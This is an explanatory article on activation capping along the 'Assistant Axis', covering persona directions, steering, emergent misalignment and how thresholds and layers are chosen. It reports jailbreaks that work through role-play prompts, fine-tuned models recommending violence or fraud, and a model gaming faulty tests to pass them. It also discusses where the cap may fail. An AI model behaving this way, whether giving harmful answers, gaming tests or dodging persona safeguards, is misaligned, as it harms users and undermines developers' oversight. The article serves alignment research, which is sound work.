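# Activation capping as a defence against persona drift, and its limits when the axis itself changes

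## Personas and directions inside a language model

Activation capping is a technique for keeping a language model in its usual character while it runs. For each piece of text the model processes, the technique measures how far the model's internal state extends along one stored direction, the Assistant Axis, and pushes the state back up if it falls below a set level. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced the axis and the cap in *The Assistant Axis*, after finding that chat models sometimes slide out of their helpful default manner into harmful or bizarre behaviour. The direction comes from measurements on one particular model. If someone later trains that model further, the stored direction may no longer match the model's usual character, and a cap that still uses it could miss the changes it is meant to stop. Judging how serious this problem is requires some understanding of how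 a model produces characters, and a little geometry.

### Many voices and one default

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a passage split into tokens (short words, or pieces of longer ones) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine the network's calculations. In pretraining, the first phase of training, developers adjust these weights until the model predicts well across a huge collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads.

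Predicting such material well depends on information about who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation has to fit what each of them knows and wants. The paper uses the word "persona" for any character that a model can simulate in this way. A freshly pretrained model can continue a pirate's boasts, a legal opinion or a villain's threats with about equal ease, and none of these voices is the model's own.

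A pretrained model can already serve as a crude assistant if the input looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI. In post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues of this form, reinforcing helpful and accurate answers, until one persona, the Assistant, becomes the default. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the model has already learned. Part of their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break each of a model's internal states into a few recognisable components. An autoencoder fitted to a pretrained model usually still works on the post-trained version. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, because some components appear only in post-training and the reused ones may be easier for researchers to find.

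If the account is roughly right, the model still contains characters other than its default persona, and the right input can bring them out. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers a model to that default.

### Activations as vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token enters as a list of numbers. Every layer computes an update from the current list and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream, and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but all the layers read from it and add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer ℓ as

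h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h₀ is the starting list for the token, Attn is the output of a layer's attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and MLP is the output of a part that works on each token separately. The formula leaves out some rescaling between layers.

The value of h at one token and one layer is an activation. It is a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point in space. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones; about 5,000 is typical for a model with some 30 billion weights. A single number in the list need not have a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.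 Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions, which may involve all 5,000 coordinates.

Four ideas from school geometry are enough to work with directions. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A unit vector has length 1, so it specifies only a direction. The projection of an activation on a unit vector is their dot product, and it measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

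The projection of a toy activation h = (2, 1, 2) on a unit direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is their dot product, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2. The length of h is 3, the square root of 4 + 1 + 4, so the cosine similarity is 2/3, or about 0.67, which corresponds to an angle of about 48 degrees. Doubling h to (4, 2, 4) doubles the projection but does not change the cosine. A cap works on projections. Cosine similarity is used to check whether two directions, such as an axis measured before and after some training, are still the same.

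In a space of 5,000 dimensions, unlike in three, two directions picked at random are almost always nearly perpendicular. If the coordinate system is rotated so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine between the two is the first entry of the second vector. That vector has length 1, so its squared entries add up to 1, and since no coordinate is special, each of them averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this argument for a space of 384 dimensions, where the result is 0.051. For 5,000 dimensions it is 0.014, which puts the two directions within about a degree of a right angle. A simulation in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gave a similar result for flat subspaces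 instead of single lines, with random pairs about 88.7 degrees apart in a residual stream of roughly 4,000 dimensions.

A cosine of 0.2 between two persona directions is about fourteen times the chance level, but the directions are still 78 degrees apart. Pushing an activation 10 units along one raises its projection on the other by only 2. Papers in this area often report that two directions overlap far more than chance would give, but such directions can still be poor substitutes for each other. The formula for the chance level also gives a slightly low figure, because a trained model's activations do not spread evenly through the space, and unrelated directions taken from them can overlap more than it predicts.

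### Finding a direction and testing it

The simplest way to find a direction for a trait is to subtract averages. Researchers run the model on two sets of texts, one with the trait and one without, and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then average the activations for each set and subtract the average without the trait from the average with it. Suppose the average with the trait is (5, 4, 1) and the average without it is (2, 0, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the unit direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) used above. The two averages have projections of 6.2 and 1.2 along u, and this gap of 5 is the largest that any direction gives.

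Averaging removes random variation within each set but keeps any systematic difference between the two sets, wanted or not. If the texts with the trait also happen to be longer or cover different topics, the direction will partly reflect length or topic. Lu and colleagues guard against this by asking the model the same questions when it answers as itself, its default state, and when it plays its assigned roles. The direction would still include any difference in literary style between a ghost's answers and an assistant's, though that style may well be part of speaking as a ghost.

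Separating two sets of texts also shows only that the direction correlates with the trait, not that it contributes to it. Two kinds of intervention test for a causal role. Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text. Adding 3u to the toy activation gives (3.8, 3.4, 2) and raises its projection from 2 to 5. If the trait then appears more often in the output, the direction can produce it. Projecting out subtracts the activation's whole component along the direction. For the toy activation, this gives h − 2u = (0.8, −0.6, 2), whose projection on u is zero. If the trait then fades, that component was contributing to it. Activation capping is related to both but intervenes less often, since it changes an activation only when the projection has fallen below a threshold.

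Steering a model requires choosing a layer and a strength. Lu and colleagues add their vector at a middle layer, at every token, and scale it to the average length of the activations there. Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb a model, so careful researchers repeat the test with a random vector of the same length as a control.

Success in such a test does not mean that the direction is the trait. Barez and colleagues consider the idea that concepts correspond to straight-line directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which models encode information along curves or across several interacting subspaces. They also caution that, although researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing harmful requests, other structures in the same model may also govern refusal, and nobody has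 ruled them out. The same caution applies directly to personas.

### Changes within a conversation and changes through training

A model can move away from its default persona in two different ways. In the first, only the text changes and the weights stay fixed. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so forty messages of role-play, or of a distressed user's confidences, alter the activations at every later token. The projection onto a persona direction can drift from message to message, and the character of the replies drifts with it. A new conversation starts again from the default. Because the network is still the one researchers measured, there is good reason to expect that the direction has kept its meaning.

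Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and usually specialised dataset, changes the model's weights, so its effects are present from the first token of every later conversation. It may only shift activations along the old persona directions, which would remain useful. It may also change how the layers write to the residual stream and what they read from it, in which case a stored direction describes the network as it was before fine-tuning. As some evidence for the milder possibility, Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and others in which the same directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy accounted for shifts caused by prompts and shifts caused by training.

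The two common forms of fine-tuning are full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, called an adapter, to some or all of the weight matrices. An adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the number of columns in the first. A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 25 million weights, while a rank-32 adapter for it has 320,000 trainable numbers and a rank-1 adapter has 10,000. A rank-1 adapter can change the output of its matrix along only one direction, however long the training runs. Studies of persona changes use both kinds of adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), for example, uses a single rank-1 adapter in one setting and rank-32 adapters throughout the network in another. LoRA is the usual choice for people who adapt open models because it is far cheaper than full fine-tuning.

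### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied case of a persona changing through training is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 ordinary coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws or expressed ill will. When the model was later asked about topics unrelated to programming, it sometimes recommended violence as a way to make quick money or argued for eradicating humanity. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports a similar result from fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. Asked for ways to raise money fast, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

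*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition of emergent misalignment that best suits a study of personas. It defines the term as an increase in misaligned behaviour that results from fine-tuning, appears on prompts and in content outside the domain of the training data, and does not come merely from a loss of ability. This excludes a model trained on bad medical advice that then gives bad medical advice, as well as a model that has started to produce gibberish.

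The share of misaligned answers varies widely between models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) puts the original result at roughly 20% for GPT-4o, against 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model. The share also depends on the scorer and on whether incoherent answers count in the total. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the recipe on the coding model, the same 400 answers were 6.6%, 4.8% or 4.0% misaligned, depending on these choices. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

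On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, Drake and Eberstadt found 3.4% misaligned answers after LoRA training on the insecure code and 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. However, full fine-tuning of the same model on openly harmful medical advice produced about 19% misaligned answers. The dataset and the training method evidently interact, so a finding about one pairing may not hold for another.

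Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. Marks and colleagues explain it through personas. They argue that a malicious or careless character would slip vulnerabilities into code, so training on such answers makes the Assistant more like that character. This fits the finding that the effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since writing it on request doesn't suggest a malicious or careless character. Domingues and colleagues list rival accounts based on the intent or context the data implies, or on properties of the training process, and note that no one has yet tested the accounts against each other under common conditions.

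The strongest evidence for the persona account comes from interventions on activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fitted a sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o's middle layer and looked for components that had become more active after harmful fine-tuning. One of these components also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Steering along its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and steering the opposite way suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The suppression was almost complete after training on insecure code and weaker after training on bad legal advice. Strong steering also made some answers incoherent or cut them short, and OpenAI concedes that the method can feel like a "blunt instrument".

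Drake and Eberstadt tested a direction of their own in Qwen2.5-32B, both by adding it and by removing it. When they added it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the direction's source model, 2.83% of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Projecting the direction out of a model fine-tuned on openly harmful data cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. The direction therefore contributes to misaligned behaviour, but about half of that behaviour in the fine-tuned model remained after the direction was removed.

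## The Assistant Axis and what moves a model along it

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, whichever character it has moved towards, whereas the direction that Drake and Eberstadt tested represents one bad character. Lu and colleagues, who presented the work at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, built an axis for each of three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which have 27, 32 and 70 billion weights. Unlike many newer models, none of the three wrote out long reasoning before answering.

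### From 275 characters to one direction

With help from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers first drew up a list of 275 roles, ranging from lawyers and gamers to oracles, ghosts and hive minds. Each role has five system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) that tell the model to play it. All the roles share 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. Pairing every prompt with every question gives 1,200 answers per role, or 330,000 per model. Each model also gave 1,200 answers to these questions as itself, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

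Models do not always play the part they are given, so a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, sorted the answers into full, partial and no role-play. In full role-play the model never mentions being an AI. In partial role-play it still identifies as an AI but shows some of the character's attributes. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers with no role-play and kept the other two groups separate, so one role could yield both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector. Each vector is the mean activation at the model's middle layer over all the tokens of at least ten answers. This left between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model.

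Principal component analysis then finds the main ways in which these vectors differ. The first component is the direction along which they vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Four components cover 70% of the variance among Gemma's role vectors, compared with eight for Qwen and 19 for Llama. These are small numbers for spaces with thousands of dimensions, and Lu and colleagues call the result a persona space. Across 18,777 ordinary chat answers, the persona components covered only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers.

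In all three models, the first component has bards, ghosts and tricksters towards one end and evaluators, analysts and consultants towards the other. The roles' positions along it correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components are much less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second runs from collective beings, such as swarms and hives, to individuals, but in Gemma it looks more like a contrast between informal and systematic characters.

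Lu and colleagues then located the default state among the roles. On a scale from 0 to 1 that spans all the role vectors, it lies 0.03 from the end of the first component but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine, so the Assistant is extreme only on the first. That extreme position is meaningful because the analysis had used only role-play answers, so nothing forced the default state to the edge. However, some of those answers were partial role-play, in which the model still called itself an AI, and they may have helped to stretch the first component towards the Assistant.

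The Assistant Axis itself comes from a simpler calculation, the subtraction of averages:

a = d − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n) / n

Here d is the default state and r₁ to r_n are the vectors for full role-play. The formula averages the answers within each role first, so every role counts equally, however many of its answers passed the judge. Repeating the calculation at every layer gives each layer its own axis.

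The cosine similarity between this axis and the first principal component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. These values are far above chance, but even at the middle layer the two directions could be up to about 45 degrees apart. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction because the default state may not lie at either end of the principal component, as they found in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of the largest model they studied.

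Subtraction always places the default state further along the axis than the average role. This makes the method dependable, but it also means that the default state's position on the axis is not evidence of anything. The direction depends on which roles are averaged, so including fewer roles like "ghost" and more like "accountant" would change it. It also depends on the language of the prompts. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that axes measured in other languages differ from the English one.

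### Pushing models along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by steering models along it. They picked 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer, which models usually accept without giving up their own identity. Without steering, Qwen was playing a debugger when a user asked its name, and it replied that it was Qwen. Steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering it became C-17, a coder who prayed to the god of the code.

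Llama took on new identities most readily, and about half of them were human. Gemma seldom claimed to be human and tended to take names that suited software or spirits. Under strong steering, both produced mystical, poetic prose, whatever role they had been given. The far end of the axis is an average over hundreds of characters, so it does not correspond to any particular character a model could become.

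Steering towards the Assistant made models harder to jailbreak (trick into giving answers that their training should prevent). The test used 1,100 pairs, each combining a harmful question with a system prompt that told the model to play a character likely to answer it. Without steering, models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering substantially reduced harmful answers but only slightly increased refusals. More often, the model answered a milder version of the question. Llama, playing a violent eco-extremist, suggested vandalism without steering and boycotts with it. Qwen, playing a hacker and asked how to avoid detection, recommended multi-factor authentication, which is harmless but does not answer the question.

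Steering away from the Assistant raised the jailbreak rate only slightly, perhaps because the rate was already high. Lu and colleagues repeated these tests with the first principal component and got similar results. They did not compare the axis with random directions of the same length, so we cannot tell from these tests alone how much of each effect is specific to the axis.

The researchers also tested the axis in base models, which have been through pretraining only. These models have not been trained to act as the Assistant, so any effect of the axis must come from what they learned in pretraining. The researchers took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions while these completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led the models to describe therapists and consultants more often, and speakers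 with a religious purpose less often. When completing openings about the speaker's personal traits, the models more often gave friendly, kind and helpful ones. The axis seems to build on helpful human characters from the pretraining text, with associations such as being an AI added later.

Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes the axes of base and post-trained models as very similar. The most direct figures come from Gemma, where the top three principal components before and after post-training have cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Lu and colleagues obtained these by feeding the base model answers that the post-trained model had written, so the comparison shows that the two models represent the same text in much the same way, but not that they would write the same text. Post-training usually changes a model far more than later fine-tuning does,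 so the result, though it comes from one model, is encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep using a stored direction after fine-tuning.

### Drift in conversation

Ordinary conversations can also move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues studied this by having other language models play the user. The researchers wrote five user profiles for each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. One profile is a perfectionist graduate student who turns to a chatbot late at night, when no therapist is available. Each profile had 20 topics, which gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The model under study had no system prompt. The researchers averaged its activations at each turn and projected the averages onto the axis.

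Coding conversations stayed within the Assistant's usual range, and writing conversations mostly did too. Therapy and philosophy conversations moved all three models well towards the role-playing end. The pattern held whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user, though the three models differed in detail. Philosophy moved Llama more than therapy did, and Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably when the user wanted a distinctive voice.

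Fifteen turns is short for current coding agents, which can work through thousands of steps. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed four Anthropic models through a coding session of 9,643 steps and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Similar drift appeared across 23 models from ten organisations. The benchmark scores behaviour and does not measure projections onto the axis, so its results do not contradict the flat coding curves, but those curves are not evidence that models stay stable in very long sessions.

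Lu and colleagues tested how well a user's latest message predicts where the model's reply will fall on the axis. They converted 15,000 user messages for each model into embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. Predictions from these embeddings accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the replies' positions (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). Bounded tasks, technical questions and requests for edits kept the model near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures moved it away, as did demands that it reflect on its own workings or describe its experiences, such as a message asking what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out".

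The same embeddings barely predicted the change in position from the previous reply, with an R² of 0.10. This can happen even if the latest message determines the model's position, because the change also depends on where the model was before. Suppose the position depends only on the latest message, and the positions produced by consecutive messages have a correlation of ρ because people tend to stay on a subject. The current position then predicts the change with an R² of (1 − ρ)/2. If ρ is 0.8, this R² is 0.10, the same as Lu and colleagues found.

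The regressions fit an account in which the model's position closely follows the user's messages, and the drift curve falls because those messages grow more intimate or more insistent. If so, a change of subject should bring the model most of the way back. Anthropic writes that therapy and philosophy conversations made models "steadily drift" from the Assistant, which suggests something like momentum, with each step away making the next one easier, but the regressions undermine that reading.

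Something similar happened in one case study, where the opening message told Qwen to play a broker of insider-trading information and its projection onto the axis fell. Questions about the broker's background lowered the projection further, while requests for explanations raised it. After enough explanations, the projection was back in the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently given unethical information until then, but now it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. In the other half it did not refuse, so a normal projection did not guarantee good behaviour while the jailbreak was still in the conversation.

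The regressions leave open whether history matters, because Lu and colleagues did not test whether the previous position adds anything once the latest message is known. Some of the high R² may also reflect the gap between coding messages and therapy messages. History can also act through the user, who is replying to what the model has just written, which is a particular concern when the user is another model. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and tracked the embeddings of their messages. Copies of the same model started from a shared region and moved towards an endpoint typical of that model, even without assigned sides. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, whereas GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

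A simulated user may therefore help create the escalation it is supposed to measure. Because three different models played the users, the difference between domains is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them, but a study with human users would give better evidence of how fast and how far models drift in practice.

### Angels and demons

Drift matters for safety only if it leads to bad behaviour. To measure this connection, Lu and colleagues built two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten innocuous questions, and they measured where its reply fell on the axis. The second turn was a harmful request, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. Pairing each of the 2,750 openings with each of 440 requests gives 1.21 million conversations.

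The further the first reply lay from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness between openings. Much of the remainder depends on who the character is. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often.

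Replies near the Assistant end of the axis were very rarely followed by harmful ones, while replies far from it were followed by anything from reliable refusals to frequent compliance. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not certain. In their tests, a cap on the axis cut harmful answers to jailbreaks by more than half, but some of its interventions will fall on harmless characters because it treats harmful and harmless characters with the same projection identically.

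The reassuring half of the result comes only from models with their original weights, whose Assistant had learned to refuse such requests. The experiment does not show how a model would behave if its Assistant had learned to behave badly.

### Several features behind one number

A projection reduces a model's character to a single number, but the default persona may consist of several parts that usually occur together. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts among the features of sparse autoencoders. They mainly studied Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model than those Lu and colleagues used. The model replied to emotionally charged messages as itself or as one of four characters (a janitor named Jamy, an English teacher named Jane, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy), and also wrote stories. The researchers kept the features that distinguished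 these settings, between 108 and 225 at each of three layers, and steered with each one to see what it did.

Fifteen features brought out the Assistant when amplified. Four, all at the earliest of the three layers, made the model break character and comment on how it would play the role. Six added habits typical of the Assistant, such as offering help or validating the user's feelings, without changing the character's identity. The other five concerned the speaker's identity as an artificial system or, at the latest layer, as Google's Gemma model. As a control, Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions at each layer. Many of these changed the text in some consistent way, but none brought out the Assistant.

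The features for the Assistant's habits often stayed active when the model played a character. On average, they were active in 82% of the Assistant's own answers and 57% of the characters' answers, but almost never in stories. The feature for validating feelings was active in at least 99.5% of answers from the Assistant and from all four characters. These results suggest that role-play adds a character to the Assistant rather than replacing it.

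Danilov and colleagues call part of this addition Immersive Simulation Mode, a state in which the model writes as a character instead of describing one. They tie it mainly to two features at the earliest layer. One was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's answers, 45% of Jane's and at least 97.5% of the other three characters'. Suppressing that feature made the model sound like the Assistant again. Both features were sometimes active when the model was answering as itself, most often when the user expressed stress or anger, and some of those answers turned theatrical. Danilov and colleagues think this may be how drift along the Assistant Axis appears at the level of features.

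They also followed this state over ten-turn conversations in Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B. With 12 emotional openings, Gemma entered the state on the first turn and stayed in it. Llama began at zero, reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth turn and then levelled off. Neither model entered the state with 12 neutral openings. The simulated user was instructed to keep up the emotional tone of the opening message, so Llama's rise suggests that the effect of context can build up over a few turns. The regressions of Lu and colleagues would not predict this. The trial was small, and in three of the emotional conversations Llama kept repeating safety refusals instead of turning theatrical. Drift may be sudden in some models and gradual in others.

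*Many Are My Names* builds an axis similar to that of Lu and colleagues by subtracting the default Assistant's average activation from that of the four characters, but it does not break the original axis into components. Steering with any of eleven storytelling features moved activations along the new axis by more than the feature's overlap with it would predict. Several distinct features can therefore produce the same kind of movement. The study covers only four characters and emotional messages, though its main findings held in Llama 3.1 8B. The exact list of features therefore matters less than the fact that they can vary separately.

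Of the four characters, Jane resembles the Assistant most in tone and subject matter, but the features for the Assistant's identity and habits are strongest in the robot. Which of the two is closer depends on how much weight each part gets, and an axis built from averages fixes those weights in advance. Two activations can have the same projection even if one belongs to a warm human teacher and the other to a machine character that knows it is an AI. Raising a low projection to its usual level restores the weighted total but may not restore the part that was missing.

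## How the cap works

Activation capping raises a low projection with one update, which Lu and colleagues apply to the residual stream just after a layer has added its output:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces h, the activation of one token at one layer. The vector v is the Assistant Axis for that layer, and the dot product ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto it. The threshold τ is the lowest projection that the cap allows. If the projection is above τ, the difference ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is positive, so the smaller of the difference and 0 is 0, and h stays the same. If the projection is below τ, the difference is negative, and subtracting that negative multiple of v adds exactly enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

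Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with v = (1, 0) and τ = 2. The activation h = (1, 4) has a projection of 1, which is 1 below τ, so the update adds one copy of v and gives (2, 4). The activation h = (3, 4) has a projection of 3, which is above τ, so it stays at (3, 4).

The update brings the dot product exactly to the threshold only if v has length 1, and a raw difference between two averages usually has some other length. If v = (2, 0), the activation (0.5, 4) has a dot product of 1 with v. The update again adds one copy of v, but the result, (2.5, 4), has a dot product of 5 with v, which exceeds the threshold of 2. In general, if v has length L, the update raises the dot product by L² times the gap, so it overshoots when L is greater than 1 and falls short when L is less than 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which restates the rule, specifies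 that v is the axis scaled to unit length.

Despite its name, the cap sets a lower limit on the projection. Lu and colleagues note that replacing min with max would turn it into an upper limit. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, use "cap" for an upper limit and "floor" for a lower one. A floor of τ along v is the same operation as a cap of −τ along −v, so which name fits depends on whether the stored direction points towards the wanted character or away from it.

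After the update, the projection is τ or its original value, whichever is larger, so applying the cap again at the same layer changes nothing. The update adds only a multiple of v, so all components perpendicular to v stay the same. Of all the activations that meet the threshold, the capped one is the closest to the original.

The cap discards some information. The activations (1, 4) and (−3, 4) both become (2, 4), so later layers receive the same value along the axis whether the model had drifted slightly or a long way. The cap preserves differences in the perpendicular direction. The activations (1, 4) and (1, −4) become (2, 4) and (2, −4), which are as far apart as before. If these activations represented two different characters, the cap would move both towards the Assistant without making them more alike.

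### Steering, projecting out and clamping

Steering and projecting out use the same direction but affect the two example activations differently. The table adds a badly drifted activation, (−3, 4), and the clamping operation, which sets the projection to a chosen target whether it was below or above it. The clamping formula comes from *Interventions*, part of the documentation for the steering library steerkit.

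| Operation | Update | (1, 4) | (3, 4) | (−3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capping, τ = 2 | h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − 2, 0) | (2, 4) | (3, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Steering by 1 | h + v | (2, 4) | (4, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| Projecting out | h − ⟨h, v⟩v | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Clamping to 2 | h + (2 − ⟨h, v⟩)v | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |

A steering strength of 1 suits the first activation, but it pushes the second further along the axis when no correction was needed and leaves the third well short of the threshold. A larger strength would bring the third up to the threshold but disturb the second more. Clamping avoids this problem but removes all variation along the axis, including the normal variation between Assistant answers.

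Projecting out a direction makes sense when the direction represents an unwanted trait. Doing so with the Assistant Axis would remove the component that the cap is meant to protect. The projection would then be zero, which marks the origin of the activation space rather than a neutral point between the Assistant and the other characters. The activations of all the personas may lie well to one side of that origin.

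A cap leaves most normal activations alone, so it should reduce a model's ability less than steering does. Meek and colleagues tested this on reward hacking, in which a model games the test of its work instead of doing the task. They gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and it cheated on 27% of them. An upper limit on activations along a direction for cheating cut this to 3% or less without significantly reducing performance on ordinary problems. They also used a lower limit to push the model towards citing a set of written rules, but this tended to work less well.

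The best result, however, came from steering with a vector that the researchers had optimised for the purpose. This eliminated the cheating, and the model solved 82% of ordinary problems, compared with 75% without any intervention. The quality of the direction can evidently matter more than how sparingly the operation intervenes. The experiment covers one model and one kind of misbehaviour, so it does not settle which operation is better for personas.

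### Setting the threshold

A low threshold would rarely affect the model, while a high one would push even ordinary answers towards an exaggerated Assistant. To find a suitable level, Lu and colleagues projected 912,000 answers onto the axis, including some where the model answered as itself and others where it had taken on another identity. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections as thresholds, and measured how each changed the number of harmful answers to jailbreaks and the scores on four tests of ability. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off.

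Lu and colleagues add that the default Assistant's average projection is also roughly at the 25th percentile, so the cap in effect keeps the model from falling below the Assistant's typical value. This is a natural floor, but its position in the pool is surprising. The default Assistant lies further along the axis than the average role, so most answers in the pool should have lower projections than the Assistant's average, yet about three quarters have higher ones.

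The make-up of the pool may explain part of this. For some of the answers in it, the researchers had assigned the model a trait, such as calm or methodical, instead of a role, and the model may have given many of these in its usual voice. Another possibility is that the axis was stored pointing away from the Assistant. This would fit the documentation that Lu and colleagues published with their code, which describes capping as preventing activations from "exceeding a threshold". The 25th percentile along a reversed axis is the 75th along the original. The threshold is close to the Assistant's average in either case, but the share of the pool on the wrong side of it would be a quarter if the axis points toward the Assistant and three quarters if it points away.

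A floor at the Assistant's average will also affect normal conversations. If the Assistant's own projections spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the threshold and the cap pushes them up. Most of these pushes will be small because the projections are already close to the threshold. The cap also acts on single tokens, including those in the user's messages, and projections vary more between tokens than between whole-answer averages. The cap therefore makes frequent, mostly small corrections, even when the model has not drifted.

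The best threshold depends on the direction being capped. When Lu and colleagues repeated the search with the first principal component, the best settings for Qwen used the 1st percentile and slightly earlier layers. The best settings for Llama mostly kept the 25th percentile but also moved to earlier layers. In both models, capping along the component prevented fewer harmful answers than capping along the axis. So two directions that seem interchangeable when used for steering, as these did, may need different settings when used for capping, and may still not work equally well.

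### Choosing the layers

Each layer has its own axis, so a cap can act at any layer. Lu and colleagues tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 adjacent layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, at many depths. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, both starting about 70% of the way through the network. Lu and colleagues published no recommended cap for Gemma.

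The paper reports that the cap had to act at several layers at once to have a useful effect. It presents this as a practical finding, but the workings of the residual stream suggest some reasons. A correction at one layer stays in the running total, but later layers add to that total and can cancel the correction. If the cap has raised an activation to (2, 4) and the next layer adds (−1.5, 1), the result is (0.5, 5), which is below the threshold of 2 again. Only another cap at that layer will bring it back, to (2, 5). Such a downward push is quite likely during role-play, because the layers before the capped ones have already written the character's traits into perpendicular components, which the cap leaves in place, and attention keeps bringing in information from earlier tokens about the part the model is meant to play.

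The axis also changes direction somewhat from layer to layer, so an activation that meets the threshold at one layer may fall below it at the next. Finally, a cap never adds more than the shortfall. By contrast, Lu and colleagues could steer the models from a single middle layer because they could make the added vector as long as they liked.

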